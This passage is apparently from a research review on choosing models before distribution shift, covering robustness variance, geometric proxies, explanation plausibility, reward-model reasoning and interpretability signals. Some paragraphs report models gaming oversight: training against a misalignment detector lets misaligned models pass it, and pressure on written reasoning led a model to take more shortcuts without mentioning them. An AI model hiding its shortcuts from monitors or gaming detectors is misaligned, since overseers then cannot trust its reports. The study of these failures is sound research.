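*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) shows that networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in how often their answers can be proved robust. Le and Cao trained ten small networks with different seeds to read handwritten digits. They stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten was only 0.057 points. They then used a program to try to prove, for each of 100 images,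 that no change to the pixels below a certain size could alter the network's answer. The program succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation between seeds of 28.9 points.

The seed with the most proofs on one set of images may not have the most on another, so it may be the wrong one to deploy. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 for the digits, but as low as 0.311 for ten networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.311 could easily be chance. A plausibility score needs the same check on a second sample of reviews from the original source, because a ranking that changes between samples is unlikely to predict accuracy elsewhere.

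### Choosing networks by their geometry

Nagarsekar and colleagues used biological data to test whether a signal that correlates with generalisation can choose a model. Their signals are geometric properties of trained networks and involve no attributions or human rationales, so the results are not direct evidence about plausibility. However, the experimental design and several of the ways the signals failed also apply to choosing models by plausibility.

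The idea behind such signals is that a network may generalise better if its training loss rises only slowly when its weights change a little. One measure of this is $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The researchers' own signal, which they call the proxy, is cheaper to compute:

$$P(h) = \max_{B}\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\|A_{\ell,B}\|_F^2}{|B|\,w_\ell}$$

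Here $A_{\ell,B}$ contains the outputs of the $w_\ell$ units in layer $\ell$ for a batch $B$ of training examples, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Each layer's term is the average squared output of its units. For both signals, the researchers chose the network with the lowest value.

For each of eight tests, the researchers drew 20 or 30 new pools of 48 networks with different learning rates, widths, depths and other settings. The validation ranking carried over well to deployment on some molecular tasks (rank transfer of up to 0.77) but not on Hydrophobic Core, a protein task (−0.10). They expected geometry to help most where rank transfer was poor.

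The proxy did contain information about generalisation. Its correlation with the generalisation gap, which is deployment loss minus training loss, was positive in six of the eight tests after controlling for learning rate, width and depth. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.35 on the molecular tasks and 0.56 on Amylase, a protein task. It was 0.01 for predicting responses to unseen drugs and −0.30 on Hydrophobic Core, the other protein task.

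On the molecular tasks, choosing by the proxy worked about as well as choosing by validation loss. On Hydrophobic Core, where the developer most needed help, the median deployment errors were:

| How the network was chosen | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Best network in the pool | 20.58 |
| Fewest parameters | 22.08 |
| Lowest training loss | 22.50 |
| Lowest proxy | 22.81 |
| Lowest validation loss | 22.92 |
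| At random | 23.05 |
| Validation loss and proxy, ranks added together | 23.49 |
| Lowest $\lambda_{\max}$ | 25.33 |

These figures leave out networks in which more than half the units were inactive. With all networks included, adding the proxy to validation loss increased the error in 22 of 30 repetitions and reduced it in 5. In the table, the combination is worse than a random choice, although validation loss and the proxy are each slightly better than random on their own.

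Choosing the network with the fewest parameters worked better than choosing by validation loss, even though the best networks were much wider. It worked because the smallest networks happened to have learning rates and other settings closer to those of the best ones, and the researchers say those settings were effectively random. A developer who looked only at the improvement over validation loss could have wrongly concluded that small networks suited the task.

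$\lambda_{\max}$ did poorly because its relationship with deployment error was reversed. Among Hydrophobic Core networks with the same width and depth, those with higher curvature had lower deployment error (a correlation of −0.76). On one of the molecular tasks, curvature and deployment error were unrelated. A developer can't know which relationship applies without labelled data from the new setting.

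Ordinary validation data were a poor guide to the fitter proteins in the Hydrophobic Core deployment set, but a developer can sometimes build a validation test that imitates the shift. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) did this for a system that predicts from training data whether a language model will become misaligned, or behave in ways its developers did not intend. The system had to work on stronger models than those in its training data. On ordinary validation data, which contained only weak models, flexible methods reached an AUC of up to 0.95 and a simple logistic model reached 0.92. On the stronger models, the flexible methods fell to between 0.74 and 0.77, and the logistic model fell to 0.79. The researchers had chosen the logistic model in advance by leaving out each language model in the training data in turn and predicting its behaviour from the others. The logistic model led very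 narrowly in that test, with 0.80 against 0.78 to 0.80, but the test did not favour the wrong method.

### A smaller gap but a worse model

Even a perfect measure of the generalisation gap could choose the wrong model, because

$$L_{\text{deployment}} = L_{\text{training}} + \text{gap}$$

Suppose network A has a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.50, and network B has a training loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.30. B has the smaller gap but a higher deployment loss, 0.70 compared with 0.60 for A.

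Mistaking a small drop in performance from ID to OOD data for good OOD performance can also make plausibility look more useful than it is. The sentiment classifiers trained under the strict rollout constraint had more plausible explanations than ordinary classifiers and a smaller drop, but they performed worse on every OOD dataset. A study that correlated plausibility with the drop could therefore have reported a success.

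The amylase results show that a signal can reduce error and still choose a bad model. Choosing by the proxy instead of validation loss reduced the deployment error in all 20 repetitions, by a median of 1.39. But in the typical network it chose, 99.8% of the hidden units were inactive, and the predictions hardly varied from protein to protein. Inactive units output zero, so a collapsed network like this gets an excellent proxy score.

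The error was low because the supervised networks had learned little that applied to the new proteins. Always predicting the training average gave an error of 1.145, the same as the median for the networks the proxy chose. The networks chosen by validation loss had a median of 2.54. A network that gives every protein the same prediction can't help a biologist decide which proteins to make. In 14 of the 20 repetitions, the predictions were too uniform to compute a rank correlation with the true values.

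Removing the networks with constant predictions did not solve the problem, because the proxy then chose networks with about 96% of their units inactive. After the researchers removed every network with more than half its units inactive, the proxy's advantage shrank to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. They chose this filter after seeing the Amylase result, so it explains the win but is not an independent test.

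Selecting for plausibility could favor a similarly limited model. A classifier that reacts only to a short list of words such as "superb" and "awful" would put nearly all its attribution on words that people mark, but it would have no basis for classifying a review that contains none of the listed words. Checking the selected model's predictions as well as its plausibility score would reveal this.

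In the main analysis, adding the proxy to validation loss significantly improved results in three of the four tests the researchers had designated in advance as confirmatory, so the study doesn't show that geometric signals are useless. Only one improvement remained significant after they filtered the pools, and its median size was 0.0004 on an error of about 0.49. All the networks were small and learned from fixed descriptions of molecules or proteins, so large pretrained models might behave differently.

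### Choosing once, searching and training

A developer can use a signal to decide which model to train next, as well as to rank finished models. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested this with two search programs that use the results of earlier trials to pick new settings, up to 48 trials in all. On Hydrophobic Core, the rank correlation between predicted and actual fitness was 0.336 for random search, 0.300 and 0.311 when the two programs used validation loss to choose settings, and 0.302 and 0.273 when they also used the proxy. With ten repetitions, these differences are uncertain. However, running more trials improved deployment results on tasks where the validation ranking transferred, but not on Hydrophobic Core.

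Training on the signal optimizes it more strongly than searching does, because every update to the weights can raise the score. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example. Suppose 10% of the models a developer might train are aligned, meaning they behave as intended. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass. A developer who discards each model that fails and trains a new one from scratch will end up with an aligned model half the time, after training between five and six models on average.

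Now suppose the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test, and that a small change to the weights can make a failing misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Training will probably find that change, so nearly every model will pass and the share of aligned ones will stay at about 10%. The post acknowledges that this outcome isn't mathematically certain, and that selection achieves little with a poor test. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, the chance of selecting an aligned model is about 2%.

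Something similar to the penalty example happened with the sentiment classifiers, where guiding top-layer attention raised the attention score but hardly changed the DecompX score. But training on a signal can also help. When Ying and colleagues trained on human rationales, OOD accuracy rose. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some signals are better used in training and others kept in reserve, and that the signals a developer leaves out of training determine what the developer can still measure afterwards.

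Choosing only once from a finished pool can also go wrong. The 50% in the example is correct only if the test makes mistakes at the stated rate among the models the developer has. About a quarter of the Amylase networks gave constant predictions, although nobody had trained them to get a low proxy score, and a single choice by the proxy picked one of them in 16 of 20 repetitions.

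## Language models' written explanations as a validation signal

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which avoids one weakness of highlighted words. Highlighting "cheap" in a furniture review wouldn't show whether the model takes the word as praise, but a written explanation such as "The reviewer is happy that the table was cheap" would.

But a written explanation is less closely tied to how the model works than an attribution is. An attribution technique applies a fixed rule to a model's weights, gradients or outputs, whereas a written explanation is just more output. The model has learned from examples what explanations look like, and nothing in that training ensures that the text describes what the model relied on. Plausibility also has to mean something different here, because there are no marked words to compare with the explanation. Instead, a person or another language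 model rates how well the text justifies the answer.

### 704 models on 19 new datasets

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, fine-tuned 402 versions of the language model T5-Large and 302 of OLMo-7B to give a label and then explain it. The training examples came either from e-SNLI, where people wrote the explanations, or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations generated by GPT-3. The versions also differed in how many examples the researchers used and how they selected them. The 19 out-of-distribution datasets covered natural language inference, fact-checking and the detection of invented content in summaries. Because the models gave the label first, the explanation could not have influenced it.

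For a human study, the researchers picked 13 models, most of them because their F1 scores were high and similar. They took 120 explanations from each model, all for correct answers on three of the datasets. Three people rated each explanation from 0 to 1 according to whether it justified the correct label.

The ratings were noisy. For one pair of sentences, three models wrote the same stock phrase about the context lacking the relevant information, and it received average ratings of 0.22, 0.78 and 0.89. Twelve of the 13 models had overall averages between 0.59 and 0.68, too narrow a range to rank them with much confidence. The other model, OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI, averaged 0.41 and produced text such as "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard".

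Yang and colleagues then compared four automatic judges with the human raters. The best was the Acceptability score, a larger T5 model's estimate of the probability that a person would accept an explanation. The model was trained on people's judgments of explanations. The score's Spearman correlation with the human ratings of individual explanations was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for Themis, 0.12 for Auto-J and −0.22 for TigerScore, on which lower scores are better. Across the 13 models' averages, the rank correlation between Acceptability and the human ratings is about 0.59, calculated from the published figures. Acceptability is therefore a moderately good substitute for human judges.

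### Better explanations and better accuracy

The researchers then computed Acceptability for a larger set of models on all 19 datasets. Models with higher Acceptability usually had higher F1. The researchers show this trend in scatter plots but don't report a correlation coefficient.

However, they computed Acceptability using the correct label, not the label the model chose. If a model answers "entailment" and gives an explanation for that answer when the correct label is "contradiction", the judge has to decide whether the explanation justifies "contradiction", and will probably give it a low score. The score therefore partly reflects accuracy. Suppose that explanations of correct answers always score 0.6 and explanations of wrong answers always score 0.1. A model with 60% accuracy then averages 0.40 and one with 50% accuracy averages 0.35, even though neither explains its answers better.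 The score also requires correct labels for the new data, which the developer lacks.

The pool also ranged from models trained on four examples per class to models trained on a full dataset. So the trend may mostly reflect the difference between models that had barely learned the task and the rest, as with the saved versions in Jia and colleagues' study.

The researchers published detailed results for four of the stronger models:

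| Model and training data | F1 on 19 datasets | Acceptability on 19 datasets | Human rating on 3 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 128 examples per class from e-FEVER | 63.2 | 0.307 | 0.639 |
| T5, all of e-FEVER | 56.9 | 0.191 | 0.653 |
| T5, all of e-SNLI | 56.3 | 0.343 | 0.678 |
| OLMo, 128 examples per class from e-SNLI | 55.7 | 0.303 | 0.643 |

Someone choosing the model with the highest Acceptability or the highest human ratings would pick T5 trained on e-SNLI, which is 6.9 points less accurate than the best model. The model with the highest Acceptability also had the highest F1 on only two of the 19 datasets, and on a third dataset models tied for the highest Acceptability. These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the researchers chose two of the four models for having the best F1 and the best Acceptability.

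The largest reversal was on SICK, a natural language inference dataset. T5 trained on e-FEVER had an F1 of 78.8 and an Acceptability of 0.185, while T5 trained on e-SNLI had an F1 of 58.5 and an Acceptability of 0.530. The style of the explanations may account for part of this gap. The stock phrase about missing information occurs in e-FEVER's training explanations, and it scored only 0.036 for Acceptability in the example above. The judge was also trained on explanations of examples from SNLI, the source of e-SNLI, so it may be biased towards models trained on e-SNLI.

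Two OLMo models differed only in which automatic judge had filtered their training examples. Their Acceptability scores were almost identical, at 0.307 and 0.303, but their F1 scores were 63.2 and 58.2. Themis gave the less accurate model's explanations a higher score, 3.03 compared with 2.77. Overall, the study gives little support for using explanation quality to choose between models that have all learned the task reasonably well.

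### Convincing explanations from a single model

Written explanations are more useful for separating one model's right answers from its wrong ones. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on four tasks, including spotting nonsensical sentences and answering common-sense questions. For each task, people judged whether 350 of its explanations were plausible, without being given the correct answers. The model's answers were correct much more often when people found the explanation plausible than when they found it implausible.

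In one of the exceptions, the model was asked where a tired traveller might rest. It chose "couch" and gave the reasonable explanation that a couch is made for humans to relax in, but the correct answer was "bed".

Chen and colleagues automated the judgment with existing natural language inference models. If the language model picks "I drove my computer to the gas station" as the nonsensical sentence and explains that you can't drive a computer, the inference model checks whether the explanation contradicts the sentence. This check needs no correct labels. Adding the highest-scoring answers to the training data and retraining the language model raised its accuracy by 3.4 to 5.1 percentage points.

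None of this shows how to rank different models. If a share $q$ of a model's explanations are plausible, its accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

where $a$ is its accuracy when the explanation is plausible and $b$ its accuracy when it is not. The human study shows that $a$ was greater than $b$ for one model, but ranking models by $q$ requires $a$ and $b$ to be similar across models. Suppose model A explains itself clumsily, with $q = 0.5$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.65$. Model B is good at making wrong answers sound right, with $q = 0.9$, $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.40$. Plausible explanations are a good sign in both models, but A is 80% accurate and B only 71.5%.

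With attributions, Ying and colleagues found the same difference between single answers and whole models. This difference may be a bigger problem with written explanations, because a model can get better at writing persuasively without its answers improving.

### Reward models that choose correctly for poor reasons

Two studies from 2026 address the developer's question more directly. They compared models that had similar accuracy but gave different reasons for their answers, then measured how well the models worked in later use. These were generative reward models, which read a request and two responses, write an assessment and name the better response. Developers use these verdicts as rewards to train another language model. As that model learns, its responses may start to differ from those used to test the reward model, so the developer is again choosing a model before a distribution shift.

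*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reward model making the right choice for a poor reason. A user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic one uses a bulleted list. If the reward model's verdicts really depend on lists, a language model trained on those verdicts will learn to write lists.

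The researchers had Gemini-3-Pro check whether each assessment identified the decisive reason in a reference assessment. They compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that chose the better response about equally often on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, Qwen3-14B did so 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%. But 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. The gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks. The researchers then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The language model improved when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, even though its rewards kept rising.

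They also trained reward models of their own, some on the correct choices alone and some on the reasons as well. The last column shows the average score of the language model trained with each reward model, which started at 53.9:

| Reward model | Correct choices on HelpSteer3 | Correct choices with unsound reasons | Correct choice and sound reason | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
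| Qwen3-8B, trained on choices | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on choices and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on choices | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on choices and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Across these six and RRM-32B, the share of cases with both a correct choice and a sound reason correlated with the later score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. For correct choices alone, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.38.

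That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published figures are 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for correct choices alone. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the remaining difference could easily be chance. Correct choices alone would also have identified the best reward model, which ranked first on two benchmarks and tied for first on the third. Checking the reasons would have helped most if the developer had been choosing between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B.

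Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons with people's written assessments. They split each human assessment into separate points and calculated the share that the model's list of reasons matched, allowing each reason to match only one point. In one case, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the better response. o3's reasons included the other response's failure to keep to the limit and name the product, and matched three of the four human points. o3-mini's reasons were favourable comments on the emoji and layout, and matched none of the points.

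Over the whole benchmark, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human points. Models ranked fairly similarly on this benchmark and on a set of creative-writing assessments by other annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The researchers did not test whether this ranking predicted how useful the 19 scored models would be as reward models.

The researchers did test two reward models they had trained themselves. One got a reward for each correct choice. For the other, they multiplied that reward by the average precision of its reasons, so it got nothing for a wrong choice and little for a correct choice with poor reasons. The two made correct choices at nearly the same rate during training. When the researchers used each to train a language model, the reward model trained on reasons gave better results on creative writing, 69.1% against 62.0%.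 On difficult requests the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

A developer looking only at the training data would have needed the reasons to tell the two reward models apart. But a harder test of their choices would also have worked. On JudgeBench, a separate benchmark, the model trained on reasons was right 82.0% of the time and the other 75.7%. A comparison of two models is better evidence that training on human reasons helps than that a score for reasons can rank a pool of models.

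Still, the reward-model results are more favourable to explanations than those of Yang and colleagues. This may be because reward models write their reasons before choosing, so the reasons can affect the choice. It may also be because the judges compared the reasons with specific human points or a reference instead of judging whether the reasons sounded convincing. Someone who hadn't counted the characters could easily find o3-mini's remarks about emoji plausible.

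Researchers disagree about whether a model can supply the reference explanations. Lai and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro to write the references for two benchmarks and to combine human comments for HelpSteer3. They argue that strong models tend to agree on the decisive reasons. Gemini-3-Pro's own reasons were unsound in only 1.6% to 5.6% of its correct choices, but it had also produced the references and judged the results. Wang and colleagues think people are still needed, because even the strongest models matched only about 40% of the human points.

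Written reasons can also stop being informative when developers train on them, which puts more pressure on the signal than using it to choose between models. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to make choices that contradicted its own assessments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who chose the version that admitted the fewest shortcuts could have picked one that took more.

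## Internal patterns that did predict behaviour on new data

Some researchers start with the rules a model might have learned and look inside the model for signs of each one, rather than comparing its explanations with a person's reasons. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. They could often tell from a model's attention patterns on in-distribution data which rule it would follow on out-of-distribution data.

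### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each model answers "true" or "false" for a string of opening and closing parentheses. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires the parentheses to pair up properly, so that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to position $j$, and $n$ is the length of the string, the rules are

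$$\text{counting: } o(n) = c(n), \qquad \text{nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could answer perfectly with either. The rules disagree on the string `())(`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthesis | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has two parentheses of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule. Its balance is negative at position 3, so it is false under the nesting rule. The OOD test consisted of 1,000 strings for which the rules give different answers in this way, and OOD accuracy was the share that a model labelled false, as the nesting rule requires.

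The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random seed. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ID validation data. On the OOD strings, 66 models scored exactly 0%, so they followed the counting rule every time, and 28 scored at least 90%. Validation accuracy could not distinguish these two groups, just as it could not distinguish the 100 BERT models.

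### Attention heads that reveal the rule

A model gives its answer at a special token that marks the end of the string. Li and colleagues examined each head's attention from that token to each parenthesis. They call a position with a negative balance a violation. A head is hierarchical if its attention weights separate violations from non-violations on at least 80% of the ID strings that contain both. The weights separate them if every violation gets more attention than every non-violation, or if every violation gets less.

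Hierarchical heads were a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule on more than half of the OOD strings. Only 68% of the models that did this had a hierarchical head, so a model without one could still nest. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned to nest.

The researchers also tested the signal on held-out models. These are the AUCs for telling nesting models from the others:

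| Information used | Random held-out models | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With random held-out models, the training settings alone predicted the rule better than the heads did. A developer who already knew how similar models behaved on OOD data would have had little reason to examine their heads. When the researchers held out every model with a particular depth and weight decay, the settings became almost useless, partly because width was the only setting that still varied within each held-out group. But a developer choosing between seeds is comparing models with the same settings, and there the heads did provide information, though an AUC of 0.73 still means ranking about one pair in four wrongly.

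The general statistics included how concentrated the attention was and how much of it fell near the end of the string. They predicted OOD behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, even though they take no account of nesting. But a program had to learn how to use them from models whose OOD behaviour was already known, whereas a developer could work out what the heads mean from the two rules.

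### Turning statements into questions

The same study also tested 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions and differ essentially only in their seeds. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the right output is "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because both are the same "does". All 79 models were perfect on in-distribution data.

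The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

The researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that, just before the model writes the question, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59, 76% mostly used the main-auxiliary rule on OOD sentences, and they included 85% of all models that did so. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly used that rule, so a developer picking at random would have got one 67% of the time, compared with 76% when picking from the models with the head. The head does predict use of the rule, but only modestly. It is more useful for ruling out models that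 lack it, since only about 40% of those mostly used the main-auxiliary rule.

### A predictive signal that works against the rule

We would expect a head that predicts nesting to help the model nest. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the attention in every head with equal attention to all earlier tokens and measured out-of-distribution accuracy again.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads consistently give violations more attention. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last parenthesis is itself a violation, and otherwise give violations less attention. For example, `())(` ends with a balance of zero, so a sign-matching head gives the least attention to the violation at position 3. The two types were about equally associated with nesting. Ablation lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but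 raised it in models with sign-matching heads.

The presence of a head can predict that a model follows a rule even when the head makes the model follow it less often. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 models track the balance and 50 only count. Tracking the balance also produces a sign-matching head, and these models follow the nesting rule on 85% of OOD strings with the head and 95% without it. The counting models have no such head and never follow the nesting rule. The head's presence therefore identifies the nesting models perfectly, even though removing it would improve all of them. The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on OOD strings.

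The reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their attention on OOD strings. When they classified them by ID attention, which is all a developer could observe in advance, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings.

The question-formation models are a clearer case for a developer, because the researchers identified those heads on ID data. Ablating the heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point, so they predicted the rule but didn't seem necessary for it. This doesn't prove that the heads do nothing, because other parts of a model may compensate for a missing head.

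Ablation on ID data was also a poor guide to what mattered on OOD data. In the parenthesis models, removing the attention patterns lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the effects of removing them on ID and OOD data had a correlation of 0.24. A developer who tested a head's importance on ID validation data could therefore dismiss one that strongly affects answers on OOD data.

### A rule that appears only on new data

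On OOD strings, some models answered "true" if the string began with an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise, rather than following the counting or nesting rule. This first-symbol rule would give an ID accuracy of only about 75%, because half of the false ID strings also begin with an opening parenthesis. These models had ID accuracies of at least 99%, so they must have used something else on ID data.

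Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training. A model may first learn that strings beginning with a closing parenthesis are always false, then learn a better rule that overrides this one on in-distribution strings but not on others. Two observations support this. Many one-layer models that ended up counting seemed to follow the first-symbol rule earlier in training. The rule also survived only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, where 18 out of 30 followed it. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay learned to count.

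A developer who compared only counting and nesting would have missed this rule. The lack of a hierarchical head correctly suggests that a model won't nest, but doesn't show what it will do instead.

### Predicting a language model's errors

An internal signal can also help predict which of a model's answers are wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Its best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed an intermediate result needed for the task.

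For example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". An important intermediate result is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers used ID examples to find the directions in the model's internal vectors that carry this information. For a new sentence, they copy that part of the vector into the model while it processes an ID sentence they have already checked:

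$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{checked}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{test}}$$

Here $r_{\text{checked}}$ and $r_{\text{test}}$ are the vectors for the two sentences, and the rows of $Q$ are the directions that carry the intermediate result. If the model chose the first name in the new sentence, the copied information should make it choose the first name in the checked sentence too. The researchers repeat this with several checked sentences. The more often the copying has the expected effect, the more likely they think it is that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct. They can do this without knowing the correct answer.

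They compared this method with the model's confidence and with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal vectors. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing correct from wrong answers on five of their ten shifts:

| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a price is in a range, with a new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
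| Choosing the right name, with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, with rephrased prompts | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten shifts. On the price task, in-distribution results would have favoured the wrong method. The probe's AUC fell from 0.955 in distribution to 0.627 with the new currency format, while counterfactual simulation's fell from 0.907 to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation's advantage was smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which cover many subjects and for which the researchers knew only part of how the model reaches its answers.

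Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. They were predicting whether a particular answer is right, and for that it helps to check whether the computation behind the answer worked. The parenthesis experiments seem to contradict their conclusion, but the task there was to predict what kind of rule a model had learned, and a side effect of learning the rule may be enough for that. Huang and colleagues also found that a causal role isn't sufficient, because some internal features strongly affected answers but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes these features correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

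These results don't show how to choose between models. The researchers tested mainly one model. They used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so they did not estimate its overall accuracy. Someone using the method to rank models would also have to find the intermediate result in each one and check that the scores were comparable.

### What these signals have that plausibility lacks

The hierarchical heads track the exact condition on which the counting and nesting rules differ. A plausibility score doesn't target such a condition, and a model can score well by using evidence that several rival rules would also use.

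A person explaining why `())(` is false might mark position 3, where the balance goes negative. A violation-detecting head attends most to that position, so it would get a high plausibility score for this string. A sign-matching head attends to it least and would get a low score. But both kinds of head predicted nesting about equally well, so scoring them by plausibility would have discarded useful information.

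Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a similar ambiguity in translation from English to Spanish. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose a masculine word could be detecting "doctor" or "male", and neither the training examples nor a heat map that highlights "doctor" can show which. The researchers argue that an interpretation should make predictions that could prove wrong. Here, that means testing the model on inputs where the two readings differ.

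In the parenthesis study, the main advantage was knowing which rules were possible. In real tasks, a developer often can't list them all. A sentiment classifier, for example, may combine hundreds of cues to different degrees instead of following one of two rules. Testing on held-out models is also important, but it doesn't set the parenthesis study apart, because Ying and colleagues did the same with plausibility and found no benefit.

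Another limit is that the models were small. The parenthesis models had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and the question-formation models had about 19 million. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to be harder to interpret in larger models. They also trained hundreds of models and tested them on OOD data to establish that the heads were predictive, which would take a lot of compute with large models.

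### A signal without named rules

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to avoid the need for named rules. They extract a circuit for each class, meaning the small part of the network that produces the answer "dog", for instance. They then compare the circuits that the same network uses in different domains, such as photographs and paintings. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another, the score for $c$ classes is

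$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

If two classes have same-class similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 (average 0.75) and cross-class similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 (average 0.25), the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A high score means the network recognises a dog in much the same way in both domains, and differently from a horse.

Across 48 models tested on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy. A common measure that compares models' internal activations had a correlation of 0.58. This is the most promising result here for choosing between models, because the method needs no data from the new setting and was tested on ordinary image classifiers.

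The measured correlation may overstate how well the score would separate near-equal candidates. The 48 models combined four architectures, from a simple network to a vision transformer, with four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. The researchers expect the score to separate models trained by different methods more easily than models trained by the same one. They prove that the ranking by CAS becomes reliable as more domains are sampled, but they assume that it matches the ranking by OOD accuracy, and their support for that assumption is the correlation.

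Nagarsekar and colleagues recommend comparing any such signal with validation accuracy and simple baselines before using it to choose a model. The parenthesis results show why, since the training settings were better predictors than the hierarchical heads on randomly held-out models.

### Agreement on unlabelled data

A developer who has unlabelled examples from the new setting can compare the candidates' answers without looking inside them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on ID data and on OOD data. When ID and OOD accuracy fell on a line like the one Miller and colleagues found, agreement fell on nearly the same line:

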